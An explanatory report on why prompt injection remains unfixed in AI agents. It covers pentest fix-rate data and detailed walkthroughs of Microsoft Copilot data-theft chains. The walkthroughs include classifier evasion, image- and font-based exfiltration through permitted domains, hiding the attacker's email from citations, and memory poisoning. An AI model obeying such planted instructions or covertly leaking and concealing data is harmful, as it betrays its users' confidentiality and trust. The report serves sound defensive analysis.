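# Why prompt injection stays unfixed in deployed AI agents

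## What indirect prompt injection is and what it would mean to patch it

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker places instructions in something the software will read during a task, such as an email, a web page or a bug report, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. Researchers described the weakness in 2022 and 2023, and companies have kept releasing products with it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a paper from two universities and Microsoft's Security Response Center, describes a wide consensus that it is the top security threat to AI agents.

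An agent here means a language model connected to tools, so that it can read files, browse, send messages or run code for a user. A bare model takes one input and returns one output. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that also keeps state from one turn to the next, plans a series of actions and changes things outside itself. The model still produces only text, but that text can include requests to use tools, written in an agreed format. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, picks out each request, runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The harness also holds the permissions, any approval prompts and the sandbox, a closed-off area where code can run without reaching the rest of the machine.

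### One email in an inbox

In an invented example, the owner of a small firm asks her agent to summarise the morning's email. The agent can read her mailbox, open documents in her cloud storage and send messages from her account. The harness combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and her request into one long text. The model continues that text with a call to the mail tool. The harness runs the call, fetches twelve messages and adds them to the end of the text.

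Eleven of the messages are ordinary. The twelfth comes from a stranger, and below a paragraph about an invoice it has a few lines addressed to any AI assistant handling the mailbox. They describe fetching the firm's confidential price list and sending a copy to an outside address as part of the assistant's job. If the model treats these lines as part of its task, its next output is a call to open the price list. The harness confirms that the owner has access to the file and opens it. The model then makes a call to send a message with the file attached, and the harness runs that too. Finally, the model writes a summary of the morning's email, which the owner reads without noticing anything wrong.

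The attacker's text reached the model through the mailbox, which was the entry point, and the stolen data left in the outgoing message, which was the exit channel. All the conventional software worked as intended, including the permission check. The attacker didn't need a password or a connection to the owner's computer.

Whether a model obeys injected instructions can vary from run to run. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) estimated the odds only as "a very good chance". Models have since become harder to fool. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* describes a public contest from June 2026 in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email his agent and extract a secret from it. Nobody succeeded in some 6,000 attempts. The contest tested only one agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 under a prompt that forbade it to reveal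 credentials or run commands in response to an email. Willison still advises against any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because the failed attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would also fail.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types the hostile instructions, as in the early examples. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would drop a translation task if the text contained an order to do something else. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name, after an older attack, SQL injection. By the end of that week Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". Greshake,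 Endres and colleagues (2023) named the indirect form in February 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*, which pointed out that the attacker need not be the user. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications, and predicted that email assistants would read a malicious message and send it on to others, like a computer worm.

Direct and indirect prompt injection harm different people. Someone who talks a chatbot into producing forbidden text mostly embarrasses the vendor. Willison calls this jailbreaking, and complains that developers who confuse it with injection dismiss injection as somebody else's problem. Indirect injection harms the user, who may lose a file. According to Greshake and colleagues, an attacker can plant instructions in web pages that a search will retrieve, comments in code that a programmer imports, emails, and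 text that a user copies from the attacker's site. The instructions can be invisible to a person viewing the page, or placed inside an image.

Such text is hard to filter because its wording may not give it away. Chang and colleagues use the example of a document with a sentence telling the reader to send the completed report to an address below. If the user asked for a summary, the sentence is content for the agent to report, but if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, it is a legitimate command. A filter that examines only the document cannot distinguish these cases. Knowing the sender helps up to a point. A request for details of a share offering may be fine from a colleague and an attack from an outsider, but a colleague can also be the attacker.

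### Why SQL injection had a patch

Most programs query their databases in a language called SQL. A website that looks up a username might build its query by inserting whatever the visitor typed into the middle of a command. A visitor can then type a punctuation mark that ends the name early, followed by a command to delete the table, and the database will run that command.

Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the command once, with an empty slot where the name belongs, and passes the name separately. The database treats whatever the visitor types as a value and never runs it. This fix does not depend on recognising an attack, so the attacker gains nothing by rephrasing.

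In 2022, Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, with one field for instructions and another for data. A reader told him that one version of GPT-3 already had two such fields. Injections in the data field still worked. By April 2023, he thought the separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with the current architecture of these models.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, made the fullest official case for that view in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that the comparison with SQL injection misleads experienced security staff. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from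 the tokens before it, and it receives both the developer's instructions and the stranger's email as tokens. Researchers have tried to detect injections, train models to give instructions priority over data, and mark which passages are data. David C argues that all three try to impose a distinction that the technology does not have. They can make attacks less likely to succeed, but he sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

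David C bases this argument on how the models work and does not claim a proof. Other evidence supports it. Vendors wrap the parts of a prompt in tags that mark who is speaking, but Willison summarises work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showing that models do not always respect them. User text written in the style of a model's private reasoning could lead the model to override its training, whatever the tag around it. At a London trade conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the company Pillar Security, said much the same as the NCSC. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Fogel said no reliable mechanism separates the privileges of system prompts, user requests and retrieved content once they form a single sequence.

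This argument is about the model, but an agent also includes the code around it. David C himself recommends safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do. Designs such as CaMeL try to restore a boundary in that code, though this makes the agent somewhat less useful.

### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

The NCSC post instead compares prompt injection to a problem from the era of shared mainframes. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at a company called Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and, as it happened, the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler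 did, so it overwrote the billing records.

A confused deputy is a program tricked by a less privileged party into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Hardy traced the accident to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and its own licence, and no way to keep them apart. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a token for her output file, and the compiler uses that token to write her output and another to write its statistics.

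The inbox agent is in the same position as the compiler, because it can open the price list and the stranger cannot. But Hardy's programmers could work out which line of code served the user and which served the company. When a model makes a call to send a message, nothing in the call reliably shows whether the owner's request or the stranger's paragraph produced it. This is why David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to assume that an attacker could gain direct use of every tool the model can call. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, our business owner's agent would lose access to her files and her outgoing mail as soon as it opened the stranger's message. That would stop the theft, but it would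 also stop the agent from sending a customer a price quote. *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, The Record's news report on the post, notes that someone who made one such proposal conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

Willison's rule of thumb for users is based on what he calls the lethal trifecta, an agent's combination of private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outside. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three, but removing any one should prevent the theft. A mailbox by itself supplies the first two. The third can be as simple as an image that the agent loads from an address containing the stolen text, or a link that the user clicks. The rule covers only theft, and an attacker who wants to delete files doesn't need a way to send data out. Fogel calls the rule a helpful heuristic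 and adds that researchers have already shown attacks that work with only two of the three properties.

### How a software flaw normally gets fixed

Prompt injection fits badly into the routine that software companies use for security flaws, from triage onwards. In that routine, someone finds a flaw, reports it privately to the vendor and commonly keeps quiet until a fix is ready. The vendor's staff triage the report by reproducing the behaviour, deciding whether it is a security flaw and judging how serious it is. Programmers write a fix, and the flaw receives a CVE number, a public identifier that defenders use to track it. The vendor publishes an advisory that lists the affected versions and what to do about them, and users install the new version.

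A member of staff who replays a reported email may see nothing happen, because the model happened not to follow the injected instructions that time. If the attack does work, somebody has to decide whether it counts as a vulnerability under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which bind the organisations that assign CVE numbers. The rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and an agent that mails out a private file seems to meet that definition easily. Yet another rule says that getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not normally count. If a vendor's defence is a filter that catches most injections, a new wording that gets through might be a vulnerability or just an example of the filter's known imperfection. The vendor often decides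 first, since many vendors assign numbers for their own products. If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide. If it is not yet public and the vendor finds no vulnerability, the finder has to go through a dispute procedure.

A fix usually closes one route of attack. Willison has collected dozens of data-theft attacks on products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, mostly by blocking the channel used to send the data out. In a case he described in July 2026, Anthropic had restricted the page-fetching tool in its Claude chat product so that an attacker could not have it visit an address with stolen data attached. Ayush Paul noticed that the tool could still follow links on pages it had fetched. He built a site of nested links, one per letter,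 and had Claude spell out the user's name, home city and employer by choosing which ones to follow. Anthropic then removed the tool's ability to follow those links, which closed the hole Paul had found but did not change how the model treats instructions on a web page.

Under the CVE Program's rules, a vulnerability can't be denied a CVE number because it has no fix or because the product uses AI. The rules are harder to apply when many products are vulnerable because they rely on the same component. Each product gets its own number if there is a secure way to use that component, and they all share one number if there isn't. Applied literally to language models, this could mean a number for every badly built agent or a single number for all of them, depending on whether a secure way to use the model exists, which is the point in dispute. Minutes of the CVE Board mention a draft playbook on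 when AI flaws should get numbers, and the working group behind it places most of the issues in applications rather than models.

The public record is thin as a result. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a separate catalogue that sorts flaws by kind, lists prompt injection as *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. In mid-November 2026, only 29 CVE records referred to that entry. According to the entry, indirect injection may belong under another heading, so the count doesn't measure how common the attack is. One of the 29 looks like an ordinary software flaw. It affects versions of the open-source program DeepSeek-Reasonix up to 2.52.0, and version 2.53.0 has the patch. A vendor can name a fixed version when the fault lies in a particular function of the harness, but not when it lies in the tendency of models to follow text they read.

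The last stage, installation, requires a fix that someone can install. A company that runs its agent on its own servers can update it for everyone overnight, which is faster than waiting for customers to do it. But many users now assemble their own agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools from different makers to a model. One tool reads private files, another reads public web pages, and a third sends messages. Each may be safe by itself, but Willison argues that no vendor can protect a user who combines them.

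### Patches, mitigations and the word "unpatched"

A patch removes a flaw, so that the same class of attack no longer works. The standard example is the use of parameterised queries to stop SQL injection. A mitigation makes an attack rarer or less harmful but leaves the flaw in place. Residual risk is what remains after the mitigations, and someone accepts it, knowingly or not. The change that closed Paul's loophole was a patch in the narrow sense, but only a mitigation against prompt injection as a class.

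A very good test result does not mean that prompt injection has been patched. In August 2026 Anthropic published an evaluation it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, covering 72 injection scenarios against its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent ran in "auto mode", in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models. Later that month the researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on auto mode that used a downloaded archive containing a malicious file, and he said it worked 80% of the time. Willison later accepted a reader's objection that this was not a classic prompt injection, since the model never followed an attacker's instructions. The evaluation's result therefore still holds for the scenarios tested, but the user's machine could still end up running an attacker's code. David C advises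 that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

"Unpatched" can describe three situations. First, there may be no fix, which is the NCSC's view of prompt injection inside the model. In that case, a customer who waits for an update that fixes the flaw will not get one. Second, a fix may exist that nobody has applied, as was the case with SQL injection for years. By David C's account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when few database-backed websites had dealt with the risk, and The Record names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among those that lost data. Third, the vendor may deny that there is a flaw, as some have done by closing reports of injection as expected behaviour, and the customer may then never see an advisory.

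## Penetration-test records: how often companies fix the flaws they are shown

In a penetration test, a company hires outsiders to attack its systems and report the flaws they find. The company then knows what each reported flaw is and how severe it is, and usually has some advice on how to fix it. Each year Cobalt, a San Francisco company that sells these tests, anonymises its customers' results and gives them to the Cyentia Institute to analyse.

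The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of the flaws they found in AI applications as high-risk, compared with 12% across all tests. The organisations had resolved 38% of the high-risk AI flaws, up from 21% in the 2025 edition. No other type of test had a lower resolution rate in either year.

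### What "resolved" means

The public summaries of the report do not define "resolved", but the press release, Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, uses "fixed" for the same 38%. According to Cobalt's *Finding States*, a flaw on the company's platform becomes "Fixed" when the customer submits it for a retest and the tester can no longer reproduce it. A customer who chooses not to repair the flaw can mark it "Accepted Risk" instead, and Cobalt will close a test either way. The 38% therefore looks like the share of flaws that passed a retest. If it also includes accepted risks, companies repaired fewer than 38%.

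Passing a retest is weaker evidence of a fix for prompt injection than for a flaw that can be fully patched, such as SQL injection. A chatbot might resist the tester's original wording only by chance, or because the company added a filter for that wording. Unless the tester tries other wordings, the flaw is counted as fixed in both cases. Some of the 38% are therefore probably mitigations rather than fixes.

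Two other numbers in the 2026 edition are not directly comparable with the 38% because they have different denominators. The typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings, but that figure describes organisations, while the 38% is a share of findings. Suppose nine firms each fix nine of their ten flaws, and a tenth firm fixes ten of its hundred. The typical firm has fixed 90%, yet 99 of the 190 flaws are still open. The second number, 52%, is the share of all findings that customers resolved, including the minor ones, which they fix less often. Cobalt's press release combines the two numbers in a sentence that seems to say companies resolve 86% of their high-risk findings but only 52% of them within five years.

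The fair comparison is with high-risk flaws from Cobalt's other tests. In the 2025 edition, customers had resolved 69% of serious findings of all kinds. SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025) gives fix rates of more than 75% for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, and 68% for cloud systems. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) reports 77.3% for APIs and 38.4% for AI applications. The gap between the two is still large, though it shrank from at least 54 percentage points to 39 in a year.

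### How much of the gap is special to AI

Cobalt has a product to sell, and some of its marketing overstates the analysis. The Cyentia Institute found that teams with a continuous testing programme are 4.5 times as likely to resolve critical findings within three days as teams that test ad hoc or for compliance. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) describes this as organisations "remediating critical AI findings 4.5x faster than their peers". But the Cyentia result covered critical findings in general, not AI findings specifically, and it compared the likelihood of fixing them within three days, not the speed of the fixes.

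The companies in the data also chose to pay for tests, so they may take security more seriously than most, in which case the repair rate elsewhere is even lower. But many may only want to satisfy an auditor. Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) reports that 40% of organisations test mainly for compliance.

AI findings are also probably newer than the rest. Cobalt began testing language-model applications only in 2022, so its customers have had less time on average to fix flaws in them than in older kinds of software. The half-life, the time a company takes to resolve half its findings, would be a better measure because it also counts flaws that remain open. The public summaries give half-lives for high-risk findings in general (10 days for top performers and 249 for the slowest tenth of organisations), but not for AI findings separately.

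Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) lists SQL injection as the most common finding in AI tests in 2024, at 19.4%, with prompt injection at 11.5%. By 2026 Cobalt put prompt injection, direct and indirect together, at 37.6% of AI findings, so most findings were still other flaws. The repair rate rose as prompt injection's share tripled, which suggests that prompt injection wasn't the main thing holding the rate down. This isn't conclusive, since the shares cover flaws of every severity and testers may have changed how they label them.

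A rough calculation also suggests that companies have trouble repairing AI applications for reasons beyond prompt injection. Cobalt gives prompt injection a severity score of 34.4%, which seems to be the share of those findings rated high-risk. If so, about two in five high-risk AI findings were prompt injections. Even if customers had fixed none of those, they would still have left more than a third of the other high-risk AI flaws open, compared with 23% for APIs.

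Customers took longer to fix the flaws they did fix, 36 days in 2026 compared with 19 the year before. Cobalt suggests that in 2025 they fixed only the easy ones and have since moved on to flaws that need architectural changes or a vendor's help. This is plausible and would explain why the fix rate and the delay rose together, but a longer delay could also mean that security teams are falling behind.

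Ordinary software also has a large backlog of unfixed flaws. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint review of how AI is changing vulnerability research, compares programmes that report flaws to software maintainers. When finders sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, 5% to 26% led to fixes. The lowest figure is for 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent directly, of which maintainers had fixed 165 by November 2026. The highest is for syzbot, an automated tester of the Linux kernel, and counts only fixes made within 90 days. Of the 376 curated reports that researchers at Google's Project Zero sent over three years, 93% led to fixes. The review warns that the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of the flaws, so the method of reporting can't explain the whole difference in fix rates.

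On these numbers, a fix rate of 38% is not unusually low for software in general. But Project Zero is a closer comparison than a maintainer who receives thousands of unrequested reports, because Cobalt's customers paid for the testing and a human tester checked each finding. The 39-point gap between AI applications and APIs in Cobalt's own data is a better estimate of the effect specific to AI applications. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the gap comes from newer findings and less experienced teams.

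### Who is able to make the repair

Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's chief technology officer, attributes the low rate largely to "issues within LLM models themselves", which security staff often cannot fix. A company that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic cannot retrain it, and retraining would not remove the flaw if the NCSC is right about how models process text.

Cobalt's case studies suggest that this is only part of the explanation. At one financial technology company, testers tricked a fraud-detection model into revealing personal data and the structure of the customer database. The fix was to limit the model to the data fields it needed and restrict what it could output. At another, a tester led a data-analysis tool step by step to information outside its permitted scope. Cobalt recommended a stricter sandbox and narrower permissions. Both companies could make these changes without changing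 the model. Ollmann himself advises customers to cut off a vulnerable model's access to data, because vendors' fixes "often come too late".

At least three parties can reduce the risk. The model provider trains the model, the framework developer writes the code that passes the model's output to a database or mail tool, and the company that deploys the agent decides what it can reach. For the inbox agent described earlier, the provider could train the model to treat strangers' emails more cautiously, the framework developer could require approval before any message goes out, and the company could keep the price list out of the agent's reach. Each change would cost the party making it some money or make its product somewhat less useful, and each party can reasonably think that another is better placed to act.

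*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) tries to ease one of these conflicts. A provider that trains its model to resist injection normally gives every developer the same model, including those who would prefer better performance. The paper proposes that the provider also supply a few special tokens that developers can insert before the model's input. With the tokens, the model resists injection almost as well as the best specially trained models, and without them it performs as before. Because the tokens are optional, a developer in a hurry can leave them out.

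Users have to take some precautions themselves. OpenAI's advice for its browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, includes staying logged out of websites where possible, checking the agent's confirmation requests carefully and avoiding broad instructions such as telling it to deal with one's email as it sees fit. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI can inspect its own models and run attacks against them continuously, while most businesses can do neither. *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey of 450 security professionals for Cobalt, in which 75% of organisations ranked third-party software as a top risk, yet 86% deployed vendors' tools without proof of security testing.

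Companies could still do more of their share. In 2025, Cobalt pointed to a shortage of expertise and to security teams that join a project late and then face pressure to approve it. In Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025), 52% of security leaders said they were under pressure to put speed ahead of security. Cobalt says companies often put the launch first when a flaw seems unlikely to cause a serious breach or a fine, sometimes without consciously deciding to accept the risk. A year later, 97% of respondents were adding AI to their products, and 61% wanted a "strategic pause" to strengthen their defences.

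### What executives and security staff believe

Most organisations set deadlines for repairing flaws. In the 2026 survey, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met these deadlines, but only 15% of the practitioners who do the work agreed. The question covered flaws of every kind, not just those in AI systems.

The test records support the practitioners' view. In the 2025 edition, three-quarters of organisations had set themselves a two-week deadline for fixing findings, but the median finding took 67 days to resolve. Ollmann's explanation is that the board may not see engineering bottlenecks or shortages of staff and money. An executive who believes repairs are on schedule has little reason to pay for more engineers or delay a product. If an AI incident occurs, 78% of practitioners expect the security team to take the blame.

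About one in five companies reported a security incident involving a language model in the past year, 18% were unsure whether they had had one, and 19% preferred not to answer. Cobalt attributes 44% of the confirmed AI incidents to employees using AI tools without approval, for instance by pasting confidential figures into a public chatbot. Fixing the company's own agents would not have prevented those incidents.

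There is less evidence on how many companies have adopted defences against prompt injection. VentureBeat asked 100 technical decision-makers, at companies ranging from startups to firms with more than 10,000 employees, whether they had bought and installed dedicated products for filtering prompts and detecting abuse. It reports that 34.7% said yes, a percentage that 100 answers can't produce, so some respondents probably skipped the question. The other 65.3% includes people who didn't know, although VentureBeat describes nearly two-thirds of organisations as having no dedicated protection. The question also excludes defences that companies don't have to buy, such as the narrower agent permissions that Cobalt's testers recommended.

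Both surveys questioned managers and security staff. The developers who would have to write the repairs might give different reasons for the delay.

### Repairs that leave the attack open or break the product

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) studied what such repairs involve in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. They define an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as a software flaw that an attacker can exploit only through what a language model does. A typical case is a program that asks a model to write a database query and then runs whatever comes back. The researchers reviewed 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source AI components by hand and found that only 41 met the definition. Another 75 were related to AI software but could be exploited without a model, such as a flaw in how a program loads a file.

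They then gave the flaws to five AI repair tools, each paired with four models, for 20 combinations in all. Two of the tools could handle only Python programs. A repair counted as successful if the program still built, blocked every version of the attack in the tests and passed all tests of its normal functions. On average, the combinations fixed 25.8% of the flaws that ran through a model and about 37% of the other AI-related flaws. The best combination fixed 22 of the 41 flaws.

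The results varied with the type of flaw. The tools did best on the three flaws in how a program parsed the model's output or passed it on, and next best on the 20 in which the program ran code the model had written. The researchers suspect that it was easier to find where to make the repair in these cases. No combination fixed more than two of the seven flaws that involved an agent choosing a tool or filling in its arguments, the type closest to the hijacked inbox. A repair for this type has to stop the harmful action while still letting the agent perform the same action for its user.

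Across all the tools, 571 attempts failed. In 219 of them, the patched program worked normally but the attack still succeeded. In another 120, the patch stopped the attack but broke something users needed. Together these make up 72.3% of the failed attempts that produced a patch.

One of the flaws was in LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data. It passed SQL written by a model straight to a database, so an attacker could use the ATTACH DATABASE command to create files on the machine. The AI tool's patch searched each query for dangerous words, so it also rejected harmless queries containing a name such as "attach". LlamaIndex's developers had instead used the database's permission system to forbid the action itself, however the query was worded. In a second case, a chat program displayed web code from a model without cleaning it. The AI tool's patch cleaned most messages but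 missed one route to the screen. The developers had put the check at the last step before display, which every message had to pass through.

Both official patches limit what the model's output can do but leave the model as easy to fool as before. The study tested only whether the surrounding code would stop malicious outputs, using fixed outputs that were replayed without running a live model.

The study measured AI tools, so it doesn't show how often human developers fail, and its success rates will soon be out of date. With the same repair tool, GPT-4o fixed three of the 41 flaws and the newer GPT-5.2-Codex fixed 22. The extra difficulty of these flaws is also less certain than the averages suggest. Before adjusting for other factors, the odds of a successful repair were 42% lower for flaws that ran through a model. After adjusting for all the other factors the researchers considered, including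 programming language, severity and year, the odds were 22% lower.

The official patches are better evidence of how much work it takes people to fix these flaws. They changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for the other AI-related flaws. The collection includes only flaws with an official patch, because the researchers needed a repaired version to check their tests against. It therefore leaves out any flaw that developers never managed to fix.

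## Microsoft Copilot: new data leaks after each fix, 2025–2026

Between January 2025 and August 2026, outside researchers reported at least ten ways to steal data through Microsoft's Copilot assistants. Microsoft had fixed those ten by mid-November 2026, so a record like Cobalt's would show them as resolved. But the three newest leaks, like the oldest, began with an email from a stranger.

Microsoft uses the Copilot name for dozens of products. Businesses buy Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook and Teams and can read whatever the employee using it can read. Copilot Personal, the consumer chatbot, keeps a user's chat history and can connect to their Gmail, files and calendar.

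### How EchoLeak worked

Aim Security, a startup, spent about three months reverse-engineering Microsoft 365 Copilot before finding a chain of flaws it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim does not have to open the attacker's email or click anything. The attack begins only when the victim asks Copilot a question.

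To answer an employee's question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats for relevant passages and adds them to the text the model reads. Only employees can question Copilot, but an outside attacker can email one of them and try to get that email into the search results. Search systems of this kind commonly turn each passage into a point in a mathematical space, where passages on similar subjects lie close together, and pick the points nearest to the question. A short email is a single point, so few questions will retrieve it.

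Aim's answer was a long email that the system would split into pieces. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that each piece was headed as a guide to a different office subject, such as hiring, leave or personnel questions, and repeated the same hostile instructions. The researchers did not know how Copilot's search engine worked internally, but in their demonstration Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various subjects.

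The email also had to get past Microsoft's classifiers, which try to detect injections (Microsoft calls them cross-prompt injection attacks) and block them before they reach the model. Aim wrote its instructions as if they were for the person receiving the email and never mentioned AI or Copilot, and the classifiers let them through. Ravia says good collections of real injections for training such classifiers are scarce. Attackers who can keep trying also get past better-trained filters by rewording their injections.

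When the model read the email, it encountered instructions to add the most sensitive information available to it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. Servers normally log every address requested from them, so a single request would deliver the secret. Copilot could not send email itself, so the attacker needed the address to appear in Copilot's answer.

Microsoft had also designed Copilot to remove links to outside sites from its answers, but Copilot detected only links written in the usual style of Markdown, a simple formatting language. Markdown also lets a writer put the address on a separate line and refer to it by a label, and Copilot left those links in place. This allowed an attack that needed one click. Aim then replaced the link with an image written in the same style, which removed the need for a click because a browser fetches an image as soon as it displays the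 answer.

The browser also enforced a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load images. The list excluded the attacker's site but included many Microsoft domains, so the researchers searched these for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint that worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and one in Teams that didn't require this. When the browser requested the image through Teams, the Teams service became a second confused deputy, after Copilot, by requesting the attacker's address and sending the secret with the request.

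Copilot normally names its sources, which might have alerted the victim. The email therefore asked its reader never to mention it, citing compliance reasons. The attack could reach anything in the model's context, including earlier chat messages and any documents Copilot had retrieved. To the researchers' knowledge, a customer's administrators had no setting that would have prevented it.

### Five months from report to publication

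Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further security problems around the flaw in May. The academic case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the completed fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim released its research.

Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that this was "on the (very) high side" for such a repair. He said the flaw was so new that it took time to bring in the right Microsoft teams and teach them about it. The flaw's newness can only partly explain the delay. Zenity Labs, the research arm of another security company, pointed out that researchers had known the techniques for 12 to 24 months, and Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack he had seen in a dozen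 products. Microsoft itself had fixed an image leak in Bing Chat in 2023 after a report from Johann Rehberger, who says it was the first vendor to acknowledge the problem. But EchoLeak passed through the mailbox, the classifiers, Copilot's display code and a Teams service. If different groups at Microsoft maintain these parts, an engineer who understood image leaks could still have needed months to get every change made.

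Microsoft said it had updated its products "to mitigate this issue" and was adding further layers of defence. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot began removing images and label-style links from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. These options restrict the entry point, but Copilot may then miss information the user needs, as Reddy and Gujral acknowledge. Customers can also decline to use them.

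### Leaks that start with a clicked link

The security company Varonis found three attack chains in which the attacker's instructions arrive inside a web address. Many AI services accept a question in the address, so a link can open the site with the question already entered. An attacker can create such a link for Copilot and send it to someone who is already logged in. The domain belongs to Microsoft, so the victim has little reason to distrust the link and a link scanner is unlikely to flag it.

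This kind of attack falls between direct and indirect injection. An attacker writes the instructions, but they reach the model through the user's input box. A model would still follow these instructions even if it could perfectly separate its user's requests from the documents it reads.

Varonis' *Reprompt* describes the earliest of the three, which affected Copilot Personal. Copilot could fetch web pages, and a safeguard removed sensitive data from the address before the fetch, but only on the first request. Varonis told Copilot to do everything twice, and the second request carried the data out. The attacker's page could then return new instructions, one after another, to send the user's location, plans or recent conversations, even if the user had closed the tab. The attack was then an indirect injection, because Copilot was following instructions from a page it had fetched. Varonis reported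 the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web.

Reprompt did not affect business customers, but in June 2026 Varonis published an attack that used the same kind of link against the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The researchers were surprised that it worked there, because the business product was supposed to have extra protection. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that Microsoft converted any web code in Copilot's answer into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so an image in the answer loaded before the conversion. Bing was a permitted image source, and its image search would fetch a picture from any address it received. In the demonstration, the attack stole the title of an email, which can be enough to expose a login code. TechRadar dates the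 fix to earlier in June.

The third chain, which Varonis called CoSnitch, again affected Copilot Personal. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) says that an ordinary link now only filled in the question, and the user had to press Enter. The researchers repeatedly asked Copilot why it could not run a question automatically, and one of its explanations mentioned an undocumented setting that made the question run as soon as the page loaded. The injected instructions could then search a connected Gmail account and send the results out through Copilot's page-fetching tool, which Reprompt had also used. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped the patches on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives CoSnitch's severity score as 8.8 out of 10.

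### Leaks that start with something Copilot reads

In autumn 2025 Rehberger noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could display a small web page inside a chat. His Embrace The Red blog post *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how he used this feature to send data out. Copilot removed image tags from the page but allowed style sheets, which can load fonts from other sites, and its rules on font sources were looser than those on image sources. Copilot showed the page's code by default, so the injected text included an instruction to switch to the preview. In one demonstration a victim opened a shared Word document and typed a greeting to Copilot. Copilot followed instructions in the document, found an email containing a code and put the email's contents into the web address of a font. Rehberger reported this in October 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 5 March 2026 (CVE-2026-24299).

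He combined the leak with Copilot's long-term memory, which Microsoft had added that year and switched on by default. A document about Albert Einstein contained an instruction that Copilot would store in memory, telling it to send the attacker any password the user pasted into later conversations. Microsoft said it fixed the memory flaws in December 2025, in both the business and personal products. The same month, Varonis reported, as part of CoSnitch, that a web page could write to Copilot Personal's memory when a user asked for a summary. Rehberger thinks the December fix consisted of better model training and more filtering of incoming text, which would explain why instructions from a different source could still get through.

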